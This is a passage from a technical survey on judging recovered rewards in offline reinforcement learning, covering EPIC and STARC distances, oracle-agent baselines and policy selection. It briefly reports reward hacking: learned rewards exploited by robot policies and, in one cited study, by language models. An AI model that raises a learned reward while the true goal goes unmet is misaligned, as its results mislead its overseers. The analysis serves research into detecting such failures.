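| Can on cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
| Open drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

The labels clearly mattered for the drawer, where the two sets of scores led to success rates of 18.3% and 61.7% from the same recordings. The comparison lacks a policy cloned from only the attempts that really succeeded. With only 60 attempts per task, a person could have marked the successes in a few minutes.

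## Checking the recovered reward

The average difference between a recovered reward and the true reward is a poor measure of the recovered reward's quality. A recovered reward can differ from the true one at every step and still lead to the same best policy, or agree with it almost everywhere and lead to a terrible policy.

### Differences that don't matter

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. *Potential-based shaping* also leaves it unchanged. It adds a term that depends on a function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential:

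$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

As with rewards for changes in progress, the intermediate terms cancel, so the return of a $T$-step trajectory changes by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the second depends only on the starting state, so the change favors no policy over another. For example, if the potential is minus the ball's distance from its goal, the agent receives a bonus when the ball approaches the goal and loses it when the ball moves away, so a detour brings no extra reward.

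*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that adding any term other than shaping changes the best policy for some reward in some environment. In a particular environment, slightly more additions leave the best policy unchanged, because only the average reward over an action's possible next states matters. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 0 have the same effect as 0.5 for both.

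In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that raw error can mislead in both directions. A reward 100 times the true one has a large error but the same best policy. If the true rewards all lie between 0 and 0.01, the negated reward is never off by more than 0.02, yet it reverses every choice.

These equivalences hold when the task is solved exactly, but not always for offline algorithms. In AWR, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature. Recovered rewards therefore need to be on the same scale before the policies trained on them are compared.

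Requiring the learned reward to have the same best policy as the true reward is also a weak test. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user likes state A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A when it can, but if A is out of reach, it chooses C, the worst state. Offline learners are especially prone to this error because the log may not show how to reach the best outcome.

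### The missing constant

Preference comparisons usually involve segments of equal length. If both segments have 50 steps, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step raises both totals by 5. Their difference stays the same, so no number of these comparisons can determine such a constant. The constant in the learned reward depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights.

Adding a constant to the reward is harmless in a task that never ends, because a constant $c$ adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy. It matters when episodes can end. Suppose an agent can end the episode now for a reward of 1, or continue for ten steps that each earn 0.05. Without discounting, ending now is better, by 1 to 0.5. If the learned reward is 0.1 too high at every step, the totals become 1.1 and 1.5, so continuing is better under the learned reward. Any constant above about 0.056 reverses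 the choice.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the end of an episode as a state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Shaping is safe only if that state's potential is zero. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step breaks this rule. To make the constant harmless, the final step would have to receive $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$, as if the agent went on collecting the constant after the episode ended. With $c = 0.1$ and a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 10 instead of 0.1.

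The same rule explains a risk of rewarding changes in progress. The reward $\gamma p_{t+1}-p_t$ is pure shaping with progress as the potential. It can favor one policy over another only because the episode ends at a state whose progress isn't zero. If the learning algorithm treats the last recorded step as non-terminal, the reward is equivalent to a reward of zero everywhere.

Comparing complete episodes of different lengths can help determine the constant. If a person prefers ending now in the example above, the constant is below 0.056. Giving every recording the same length avoids the problem, as long as the policy also runs for a fixed time.

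### Measures and the data behind them

The simplest measure is the rank correlation between the true and recovered returns of a set of complete trajectories, where a return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. The trajectories usually come from the log, so the result describes only behaviour in the log. The correlation also doesn't show which steps earned the reward. On hopper-medium, where the return is almost proportional to episode length, even a constant reward would give a nearly perfect correlation.

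Shaping can distort this measure if trajectories start in different places. Gleave and colleagues tested a version that uses ordinary correlation instead of ranks, in a task where a point moves along a line. This version gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the recovered reward gives the preferred segment the higher total. It is the only one of these measures that doesn't need the true reward. The held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so they test the reward on familiar behaviour. Accuracy isn't affected by the size of the difference between two totals, or by a constant added to the reward. It can also penalise harmless shaping. For example, if neither segment reaches the goal, a sparse true reward gives both the same total, but a shaped version gives a higher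 total to the one that gets closer.

EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced, removes shaping before it compares rewards. It replaces each reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random, independently of one another. The average reward for leaving a state reveals its potential, which the formula then cancels. EPIC next calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and no correlation gives 0.71.

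Random combinations of states include impossible jumps, such as from one side of a wall to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such transitions because it was never trained on them. DARD, a related distance, uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic transitions. The problem disappears if both rewards depend only on the current state. The formula then reduces to $\gamma$ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward, so EPIC only compares the two rewards on states in the coverage distribution.

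STARC distances go further by also removing differences that average out over next states. One version replaces the reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value function of some fixed policy $\pi$ under the reward in question. This is the advantage of action $a$, the same quantity that AWR uses to weight actions. The next steps are to rescale both results to a standard size and measure the distance between them. In theory the comparison covers every transition in the environment, while in practice it uses samples. With an offline log, a natural choice for $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, though the log then gives advantages only for recorded actions.

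Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance also bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so that loss is small if and only if the distance is small. The worst case covers every pair of policies, including many that an offline learner could never find, so a large distance need not mean a bad result on a particular log.

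They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the true loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. In a continuous task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct value is zero. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward, so the order was right but the numbers meant little by themselves. Anyone who reports such a distance should also report distances for reference rewards like these.

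### The choice of test data

Gleave and colleagues showed how much the coverage distribution matters in a maze where a point has to get around a wall. They measured EPIC on data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two, then trained new policies by trial and error on each reward. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return |
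| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Data from random and expert behaviour rarely include that spot, so Mirage looks better than any learned reward on those data. Yet the policy trained on Mirage has the lowest return in the table.

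An offline learner would be safer in one respect, because it uses only the rewards of logged transitions, and errors in states the log never visits can't affect training. But a log of a million transitions may include a few visits to states where the recovered reward is wrongly high, and a value-based algorithm could learn to repeat them. The reward model is also trained on a small labelled part of the log and must then score the rest, which may look quite different.

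Model-based algorithms, which train on predicted transitions, have less of this protection. *LEASE* (2024), a study of offline preference learning, reports that they are more sensitive to reward errors than methods such as CQL and IQL.

### Does a better reward give a better policy?

A short calculation shows when it should. Let $\epsilon$ be the average absolute error of the recovered reward on the log. Suppose that the policies under consideration visit no state-action pair more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the log. The predicted return of each policy is then wrong by at most $K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The policy with the best predicted return therefore falls short of the truly best one by at most

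$$\frac{2K\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 10, the loss is at most 20. If $K$ is 50, the bound is 100, so it guarantees nothing. A recovered reward may be correct on 99% of the log and give 1 instead of 0 on the rest. Its average error is 0.01, but a policy that spends all its time in the incorrect 1% has a predicted return of 100 and a true return of 0.

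A method that stays close to cloning keeps $K$ fairly small, but one that allows any recorded action, however rare, does not. This may help explain why the cloning-based CRR worked with learned rewards in Konyushkova and colleagues' experiments while D4PG failed.

The same experiments provide some of the most direct offline evidence on reward quality. Konyushkova and colleagues treated the reward as a classifier of successful steps and tested it on the step-labelled episodes they used to choose settings. Accuracy was useless because successful steps are rare, so a model that calls every step a failure still has high accuracy. Recall was useless too, because a model can get perfect recall by calling every step a success. The loss on held-out data was misleading because the labels in that data were artificial.

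Precision (the share of predicted successes that are real) and two scores that combine precision and recall worked better. All three correlated with the final policy's return. Very high scores reliably went with good policies. Lower scores were hard to interpret and were not a reliable reason to reject a reward model, since some poor reward models still trained useful policies on the insertion task.

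In their work on RoboReward, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate rewards gave better policies, but they trained those policies online.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, provide the clearest counterexamples. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons from a scripted teacher and then trained policies by trial and error. The "learned return" columns show the total reward that the learned model gives to each policy:

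| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned return, learned-reward policy | Learned return, true-reward policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The bad policies have higher learned returns, so the fault lay in the learned rewards, not the optimiser. In the feeding task, nearly all recordings show the spoon approaching from in front of the face, so the model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance to the mouth. This works until the spoon passes the mouth and keeps going behind the head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because the model rewarded joint speed. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy,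 though it raised test accuracy only slightly.

A pessimistic learner might avoid some of these failures, because it has no reason to move behind the head if the log contains no such movements. A more diverse log would give less protection. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the offline form of the problem under the name "reward confusion".

A recent result seems to suggest that reward quality hardly matters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of training a reward model on 60 scripted comparisons per task. The models assigned markedly different probabilities to held-out answers, yet IQL policies trained on their rewards performed similarly across 12 D4RL tasks, either matching the policy trained on the true reward or doing slightly worse.

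Two things limit what this result shows. On many D4RL datasets, offline RL can learn a good policy even from wrong rewards. The held-out score also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling them makes every prediction more confident without changing which segment has the higher predicted reward. Two models can therefore have different scores but the same best policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that, for language models, a reward model's accuracy alone may not track how much a policy improves, but the variance of its rewards on the starting policy's outputs does. Variance and accuracy together best predicted improvement in the true reward. Reward models that were accurate on other systems' outputs but inaccurate on the policy's own outputs tended to cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises but the true reward doesn't. Those policies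 trained on their own new outputs, so the result may not carry over to a fixed log, but it supports testing a reward on behaviour that the trained policy favours.

### Visible signs of failure

Yang and colleagues plotted a preference-trained model's predictions against the true rewards and found that the predictions bunched in the middle. Bunching is harmless in theory if it preserves the order and relative spacing of the rewards, since their scale doesn't matter. It is a problem when the predicted reward no longer separates good steps from mediocre ones. Training several models from different random starts can reveal this. If predicted rewards vary by 0.1 across the log and the models' predictions for a typical step also differ by 0.1, much of the apparent ranking is noise.

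**High rewards where data are sparse.** If the highest-scoring 1% of steps are far from anything a person has labelled, the reward model is extrapolating where its errors matter most. A person has to review these steps, because some may be excellent behaviour that nobody labelled.

A policy's predicted return can rise while its true return falls, and without the true reward only the rise is visible. A warning sign is a predicted return far above that of any recorded trajectory under the same learned reward. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the spinning policy had 13 times the learned return of a policy that usually reached the target. A high prediction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the learned reward is bad, because stitching or an inflated value function can also produce a predicted return above anything in the log.

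### Checks without a true reward

1. Before training the reward, set aside whole trajectories, and preferably whole operators or recording days. Neighbouring pieces of one trajectory are too similar for a fair test. Measure preference accuracy on the held-out trajectories. With 100 independent pairs and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points.
2. Compare that accuracy with simple rules, such as "the faster segment wins" or "the later segment wins". If a rule does as well, the model may have learned nothing more.
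3. Plot the rewards over the whole log, and compare their spread with the disagreement between several models.
4. If episodes can end, find out whether the learned reward favours stopping early or carrying on, and ask a person about complete episodes of different lengths.
5. Watch the segments with the highest and lowest rewards, especially those least like the labelled ones. Label the doubtful ones and retrain.
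6. Change inputs that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting, and see whether the reward moves. Remove any that the task doesn't need.
7. Train a second reward on different labels and compare the two with EPIC or a rank correlation. Disagreement means that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same log can share a mistake. Every feeding model trained on approaches from the front could learn the same signed distance.
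8. Train the policy, then find the logged segments whose actions it makes much more likely than the behaviour policy did. Ask a person to compare them with ordinary segments from similar starting points. If the person often prefers the ordinary ones, add those answers to the training data and return to step 3.

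## Comparing with an oracle agent that knows the true reward

Errors in a recovered reward matter only if they make the policy worse. On a benchmark, a tester can measure this effect by comparing the policy's true return with an oracle agent's. Several papers report that policies trained on their recovered rewards match or beat the oracle agent. Some of these results are strong evidence for the methods, but on some datasets a constant reward would have done as well.

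### What has to be equal

The comparison isolates the effect of the reward only if nothing else differs between the two agents, so they must train on the same transitions and treat episode endings the same way. If a method trains only on the segments that people compared, its oracle agent should train only on those segments too. A second oracle agent trained on the whole log would show how much the method loses by leaving out the rest.

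The algorithm has to match down to the size of the network. Li and colleagues ran CQL with two hidden layers per network, and again with three layers and a slightly different way of producing actions. These are the D4RL scores over ten seeds:

| Dataset | Hidden layers | True reward | Zero reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 2 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 3 | 88.0 | 75.5 |
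| hopper-medium | 2 | 85.0 | 55.0 |
| hopper-medium | 3 | 48.0 | 61.7 |

On both datasets, switching the network reverses which reward does better. The reversal on Hopper could be noise, because some of the standard errors there are about 12 points, but those on HalfCheetah are only 1 to 2 points. Li and colleagues found the two versions similar overall, and they are similar on most of the datasets. Still, if a recovered reward is tested with one network and an oracle agent with the other, their scores could differ by 13 points for reasons unrelated to the reward.

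Both agents also need the same tuning budget and the same number of training steps. In the kitchen tasks, Shin and colleagues found that policies improved faster with a learned reward than with the true one, so stopping both agents early would favour the learned reward.

If a team adjusts the scale or offset of its recovered reward, it should adjust the true reward as well, which is easy to overlook. These adjustments can change what an algorithm learns. TD3+BC, for example, gives its value term less weight when the values are larger. Suppose the values are all positive and average 100, and someone adds 1 to every reward in a task that never ends. With a discount of 0.99, the average value doubles. The best policy stays the same, but the algorithm now gives half as much weight to differences in value and stays closer to cloning.

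### Other references called oracles

Shin and colleagues call a scripted teacher's answers "oracle preference labels", but a policy trained on those answers isn't an oracle agent, because it still depends on a recovered reward. Comparing with both helps explain why a policy trained on human answers falls short. On the medium maze, policies trained on a scripted teacher's answers and on people's pooled answers both fell about 12 points short of the oracle agent's return. The loss therefore probably comes from learning a reward from only 15 comparisons rather than from human mistakes.

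The demonstrator's score, another common reference, measures how good the data are, while the oracle agent's score shows what an algorithm can learn from them. In Li and colleagues' experiments on halfcheetah-medium, ATAC with the true reward beat the behaviour policy by about ten points. If an agent trained on a recovered reward had only matched the behaviour policy there, it would have done no better than cloning.

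Some methods, such as the forward-backward agents in Yang and colleagues' work, use true rewards only after training. Outperforming them therefore doesn't show that an agent would outperform one trained on the true reward throughout.

Decision Transformer can receive the true reward by accident. At test time, its input includes the return still to be collected, which a program updates by subtracting each reward as it arrives. If the simulator supplies the true reward for this update, a policy trained on a wrong reward gets information about the true reward while it acts. Li and colleagues prevented this by supplying the wrong rewards at test time too.

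### Measuring from the best trivial reward

On halfcheetah-medium-replay, Shin and colleagues' learned rewards score between 94.0 and 100.0 on their scale, where the oracle agent gets 100. These scores are less impressive when compared with that of a constant reward on the same scale.

The learned-reward and trivial-reward results both use AWR and three seeds. Shin and colleagues don't explicitly state that both use the same oracle runs, but the oracle return in their user study, 134.6, is the same as in the trivial-reward test. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the returns were 4,138.2 with the true reward, 3,934.7 with the average reward and −285.8 for a random policy. By arithmetic, the constant reward scores

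$$100\times\frac{3934.7+285.8}{4138.2+285.8}=95.4$$

A learned reward that scores 94.0 is therefore worse than a constant.

A more informative scale puts the best trivial reward at 0 and keeps the oracle agent at 100:

$$\text{rescaled score}=100\times\frac{J(\hat r)-J_{\text{trivial}}}{J(r)-J_{\text{trivial}}}$$

where $J(\hat r)$, $J(r)$ and $J_{\text{trivial}}$ are the true returns of the agents trained on the recovered reward, the true reward and the best trivial reward. A score of 98.8 on the original scale becomes $(98.8-95.4)/(100-95.4)$, or about 74, and 94.0 becomes about −30.

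The table applies this to five datasets. The scores in brackets are rescaled scores calculated from the published figures. The last column shows a version of OPRL that picks pairs by information gain and estimates uncertainty with dropout, by running one network many times with random parts switched off.

| Dataset | Best trivial reward | Random pairs | Disagreement | Dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
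| maze2d-umaze | 12.8 | 78.2 (75) | 93.5 (93) | 61.3 (56) |
| maze2d-medium | −11.5 | 71.6 (75) | 86.4 (88) | 44.4 (50) |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 95.4 | 98.8 (74) | 100.0 (100) | 94.0 (−30) |
| halfcheetah-medium | 97.5 | 102.2 (186) | 103.0 (218) | 99.1 (65) |
| hopper-medium | 103.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

On the original scale, random pairs seem to work much better on halfcheetah-medium-replay than on the mazes. After rescaling, all three scores are about 75, but the maze scores are much more reliable because an error of one point on the original scale becomes about one point on the medium maze, 22 points on halfcheetah-medium-replay and 39 on halfcheetah-medium. The rescaled score of 218 mainly shows that the difference between the oracle agent and a constant reward is too small to use as a unit.

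Hopper-medium has no rescaled scores because the constant average reward beat the true one. The constant reward also beat every reward learned with Shin and colleagues' five ways of choosing comparisons, both there and on hopper-random, hopper-medium-replay and hopper-medium-expert. Equal-length comparisons don't determine the constant term in a learned reward, so some of the learned rewards may have favored falling early.

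The zero point should be the score of the best agent that learned without reward information, whether it used cloning or a trivial reward, because the best trivial reward alone isn't always a fair baseline. On halfcheetah-expert, Sestini and colleagues' TD3+BC agent scored 96.2 with the true reward and 96.1 with the recovered one. With the better trivial reward, it scored only 13.5, so the rescaled score is almost exactly 100. But cloning, which uses no reward, scored 105.2 on the same data. TD3+BC performs badly with trivial rewards, which makes any reasonable reward look valuable.

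### Why a policy can beat the oracle agent

An oracle agent is trained with an imperfect algorithm on limited data, so it may fall short of the best possible policy, and another method can achieve a higher true return. Sestini and colleagues call their oracle an "expected upper bound", but their own method exceeded it.

The oracle agent may simply be weak. On halfcheetah-expert, choosing comparisons by disagreement gave Shin and colleagues a score of 176.4. Their oracle agent's return there was only 467.8, though it reached 4,096.0 on the medium data, which come from a much less skilled policy. The score of 176.4 works out to a return of about 1,044, or about 11 on D4RL's 100-point scale, so both agents performed poorly and the oracle agent was slightly worse.

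The returns of four algorithms on this dataset show how much the reference can vary:

| Algorithm | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWR | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 |
| BCQ | 63.6 | 115.8 | −32.4 |
| CQL | 258.2 | 45.5 | 3,546.6 |
| BEAR | 11,329.1 | 11,268.9 | 10,627.6 |

If CQL's oracle agent is scored as 100, CQL with every reward set to zero scores 704. BEAR with a constant reward would score 1,533 on the scale where AWR with a learned reward scored 176.4. The data can support a return above 11,000, so they clearly aren't the reason for a return of 468. A tester whose oracle agent falls this far below another algorithm on the same data should change the algorithm or its settings before comparing rewards.

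Noise can also produce scores above 100, especially with only three seeds. Shin and colleagues' second average gives the best and worst seeds less weight, and it lowers the 176.4 on halfcheetah-expert to 127.3. It also lowers the score for choosing pairs by information gain from 124.6 to 66.4, so the same three runs put that method well above the oracle agent by one average and well below it by the other.

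The noise may be in the oracle agent's own runs. On halfcheetah-random, the disagreement method scored 113.7 by the ordinary average and 101.6 by the second average. The oracle agent's ordinary average was 11.0, but raw returns from Shin and colleagues' sensitivity tests imply that its second average was about 36. One bad oracle run probably accounts for much of the learned reward's lead.

Li and colleagues had a similar surprise with PSPI on hopper-medium-expert. With random rewards, it averaged 101.1, about expert level, over the two seeds they used to choose its settings, but only 58.8 over ten new seeds.

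Unequal tuning makes such luck more likely to favour the new method. Suppose a team tries four equally good versions of its reward and reports the best, but trains only one oracle agent. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the best of the four will look about 3 points better than it is.

A recovered reward can also be easier to learn from than the true one. In the kitchen tasks, the true reward arrives only when the robot completes a subtask, while a learned reward can rise as the gripper approaches the kettle. Shin and colleagues suggest that this shaping explains why their learned rewards scored 105.0 and 158.8 on kitchen-complete, and they cite earlier work in which preference-based shaping helped agents that already had the true reward. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the order of the two scores reverses under the second average, to 138.5 and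 102.8, and because AWR's oracle return was only 0.3, compared with 0.8 for CQL and BEAR.

Sestini and colleagues tested a related explanation more directly. On halfcheetah-medium, TROFI scored 55.1 and the oracle agent 48.2. The value function's estimates correlated at 0.56 with the discounted rewards along recorded trajectories when both used the learned reward, but at 0.14 when both used the true reward. The oracle agent improved when they rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one, using a factor chosen in preliminary experiments. Since rescaling adds no information about the task, at least part of the oracle agent's deficit came from the scale of its reward.

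The correlation itself explains less, since on halfcheetah-medium-replay it was 0.59 with the learned reward and 0.74 with the true one, yet the policies scored almost the same (45.3 and 44.2). A low correlation also doesn't necessarily mean that the value function is wrong, because the value function estimates the rewards the learned policy would receive, while the recorded rewards came from the behaviour policy.

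To test both explanations, one can train a second oracle agent on a rescaled or shaped version of the true reward. If it performs as well as the agent trained on the recovered reward, the recovered reward was easier to learn from but didn't describe the task better.

### Claims of matching the true reward

On 12 D4RL running and hopping datasets, Sestini and colleagues' TROFI had a total score of 1,017.4, compared with 992.0 for the oracle agent and 582.6 for behavioral cloning. On a scale where cloning scores 0 and the oracle agent scores 100, TROFI scores 106, or between 92 and 99 if the same share of trajectories is ranked on every dataset.

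But the cloned policy and the oracle agent may both be too weak as references. The cloned policy scored 11.4 on walker2d-medium, while Li and colleagues' cloned policy scored 68.1. With a better cloned policy, less of the gain would be attributable to the reward. TROFI led the oracle agent by 21.0 points on hopper-medium and 21.9 on hopper-medium-replay, and these two leads together exceed its total lead of 25.4. On hopper-medium, the oracle agent scored only 59.3 and TROFI 80.3, while ATAC had scored 94.0 with every reward set to zero.

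Matching the oracle agent can be misleading, as the robot-hand tasks show. Over 12 datasets, TROFI totalled 128.4 and its oracle agent 124.0, but behavioral cloning totalled 706.6. When Sestini and colleagues kept the recovered reward but replaced TD3+BC with IQL, the total rose to 588.3. TD3+BC was failing on most of these tasks with either reward, so the close match between TROFI and its oracle agent provides almost no evidence about the quality of the recovered reward.

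The strongest evidence for TROFI comes from halfcheetah-medium-expert, where cloning scored 67.6, the oracle agent 88.9 and TROFI 92.5. TROFI still scored 90.0 after a program misplaced 20% of the ranked trajectories to imitate human mistakes. Neither cloning nor the trivial rewards came near these scores, so the ranking must have supplied useful information.

Shin and colleagues also report controls with trivial rewards, in a separate table from the learned rewards. Their claim that about 15 comparisons can nearly replace the true reward holds up on the small maze after rescaling, and somewhat less well on the medium maze. The Hopper datasets can't test the claim, because the true reward worked little or no better there than a constant one.

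Xu and colleagues test their binary labels against the right kind of oracle agent, one trained with the same algorithm on the true rewards. The agent trained on the labels often matches this oracle, but how strongly that supports the labels depends on the datasets, since a match on halfcheetah-medium-expert would be much stronger evidence than a match on hopper-medium.

Across nine datasets combined, Luo and colleagues' OTR closed about 97% of the gap between cloning, a rough zero point for the comparison, and the oracle agent. But OTR trained its policy with IQL, which lost less than five points on walker2d-medium-expert when Li and colleagues set every reward to zero. The best result without rewards could therefore be higher than cloning's, which would make the 97% less certain.

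All these comparisons have a reasonable defence. A game developer or hospital without a reward function wants a good policy, and it may not matter whether the reward, the data or the algorithm made it good. If the learned agent matches an adequate oracle agent, the whole procedure lost little by not having the true reward. In Sestini and colleagues' case, the alternative is a hand-written reward that someone has to design and maintain. They add that games change daily during production, so a developer can reuse a reward model each time the agent needs retraining.

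For that purpose, though, the important comparison is with the cheapest method that works. If cloning or a zero reward gives the same policy, the developer doesn't need to collect preferences. A reward that did well only because the data were good may also fail when it is reused on next month's data. For a similar reason, Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the true one, which separates what an algorithm gains by maximising reward from what it gains by staying close to good data.

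### The agents to train

A sound comparison needs at least these agents, all trained on the same log:

| Agent | What it learns from | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | All recorded actions | Whether copying the data is enough |
| Filtered cloning | The best trajectories, chosen once by the recovered reward and once by the true reward | Whether the reward is useful simply for choosing what to copy |
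| Trivial rewards | Zeros, a constant, and the recovered rewards shuffled among the transitions | How well the offline RL algorithm does without information about the task |
| Recovered reward | The recovered reward for each transition | The result under test |
| Tuned oracle agent | The true reward, with the same tuning budget and choice of scales | What the data and algorithm allow |

Shuffling the recovered rewards keeps their average and spread but breaks their connection to behaviour. This makes it a fairer control for an algorithm like TD3+BC, which performs poorly when rewards average zero.

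The oracle agent should outperform every agent trained without reward information by several times the uncertainty in the difference. If it doesn't, researchers can't use that dataset and algorithm to rank recovered rewards. Papers should also report raw returns and, where possible, the best known result on the same data, so that readers can recognise a weak oracle agent even when its score is 100 by definition.

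## Tuning, selecting and scoring policies

Every offline algorithm has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, network size and strength of the pessimism. Researchers usually train policies with many different settings, run them all in the environment and keep the one with the highest true return. They can't do this without a true reward. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone who had the reward could train on it directly and wouldn't need imitation.

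According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most offline RL papers avoid the problem of choosing settings and report results for the best ones. This also happens in work on missing rewards. For example, *SynIL* (2026), which estimates a reward from imperfect demonstrations, has a setting that its developers tuned by hand for the highest correlation with the true reward.

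The advantage of picking the best setting can be large. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) analysed published results for 30 settings of CQL on a Hopper dataset. The average return was 1,773, which is what a user would expect from picking a setting at random, while the best was 2,832, which is what a paper would normally report.

### Defaults and settings from other tasks

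Using an algorithm's default settings requires no tuning trials but often gives a poor policy. In their JumpStart study, Omi and colleagues tested six algorithms on 25 environments. On their scale, where 1 means doing as well as the data, the defaults of a popular software library scored 0.47 and full tuning scored 0.93.

They also derived better defaults from other environments. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of trials from each environment except the test ones, then took the median of each numerical setting and the most common value of each categorical one. These defaults scored 0.70, about halfway between the library's defaults and full tuning, and required no trials in the test environment.

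This is a good starting point for someone without a reward, but Omi and colleagues trained the value-based algorithms on recorded rewards, and a recovered reward may have a different scale. A borrowed AWR temperature, for example, makes sense only if the user first rescales the recovered reward to match the recorded ones.

Settings can also be chosen on a single similar task whose reward is known. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) chose two loss weights on one Hopper dataset and used them everywhere else. This is risky because the setting that matters most can change from task to task. Omi and colleagues found that the learning rate usually mattered most for ACT, but on the complete kitchen data and the cloned door data, the number of predicted actions the robot carries out before predicting again mattered most. A source task where that number hardly matters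 gives little help in choosing it.

### Estimating returns from the log

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates a policy's return without running it. It trains a value function in much the same way as Q-learning but keeps the policy fixed. For each recorded step, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy under evaluation would take next. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the next state's values are 10 for going left and 4 for going right. Q-learning uses the larger value and gets a target of 10. If the policy would go right, FQE gets 4.6. The average value over the starting states is then an estimate of the policy's return.

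Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared policies' estimated values with their true returns on ten simulated control tasks. They trained 256 policies per task with cloning, CRR and D4PG, and measured each policy's true return over 100 episodes. The value functions from the original training nearly always overestimated the return. On the humanoid tasks, their estimates were highest for D4PG's policies, which actually performed worst. Retraining the value function with FQE greatly reduced the overestimation. For cloning and CRR, FQE's ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks.

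They also measured regret at 5, which is how much worse the best of the five policies with the highest estimates is than the best policy overall. For cloning and CRR it was often close to zero, so a user who could try five policies would usually find one nearly as good as the best. D4PG's policies remained hard to rank on the humanoid tasks, probably because they depart furthest from the data.

However, FQE needs a reward for every recorded step, and Paine and colleagues used the true one. With a recovered reward, FQE can detect a policy that fails to maximise that reward, but not an error in the reward itself. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, even a perfect estimate of the learned return would have led to selecting the policy that made the robot spin instead of reach its target.

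FQE cannot compare two recovered rewards if it scores each policy by the reward that trained it, because the two rewards are on unrelated scales. A better approach is to hold back some labels, fit a separate reward model to them and use it to score every candidate policy. This model may still share mistakes with the recovered rewards because it learns from the same log.

FQE has its own settings, and Paine and colleagues left open the problem of how to choose them. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (Miyaguchi, 2022) proposes four methods for choosing them, with bounds on the resulting error.

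### Comparing policies with demonstrations

A user with good demonstrations can hold some back and measure how much each policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's in the same states. The user can compute this action error without a reward or a trial run of the policy.

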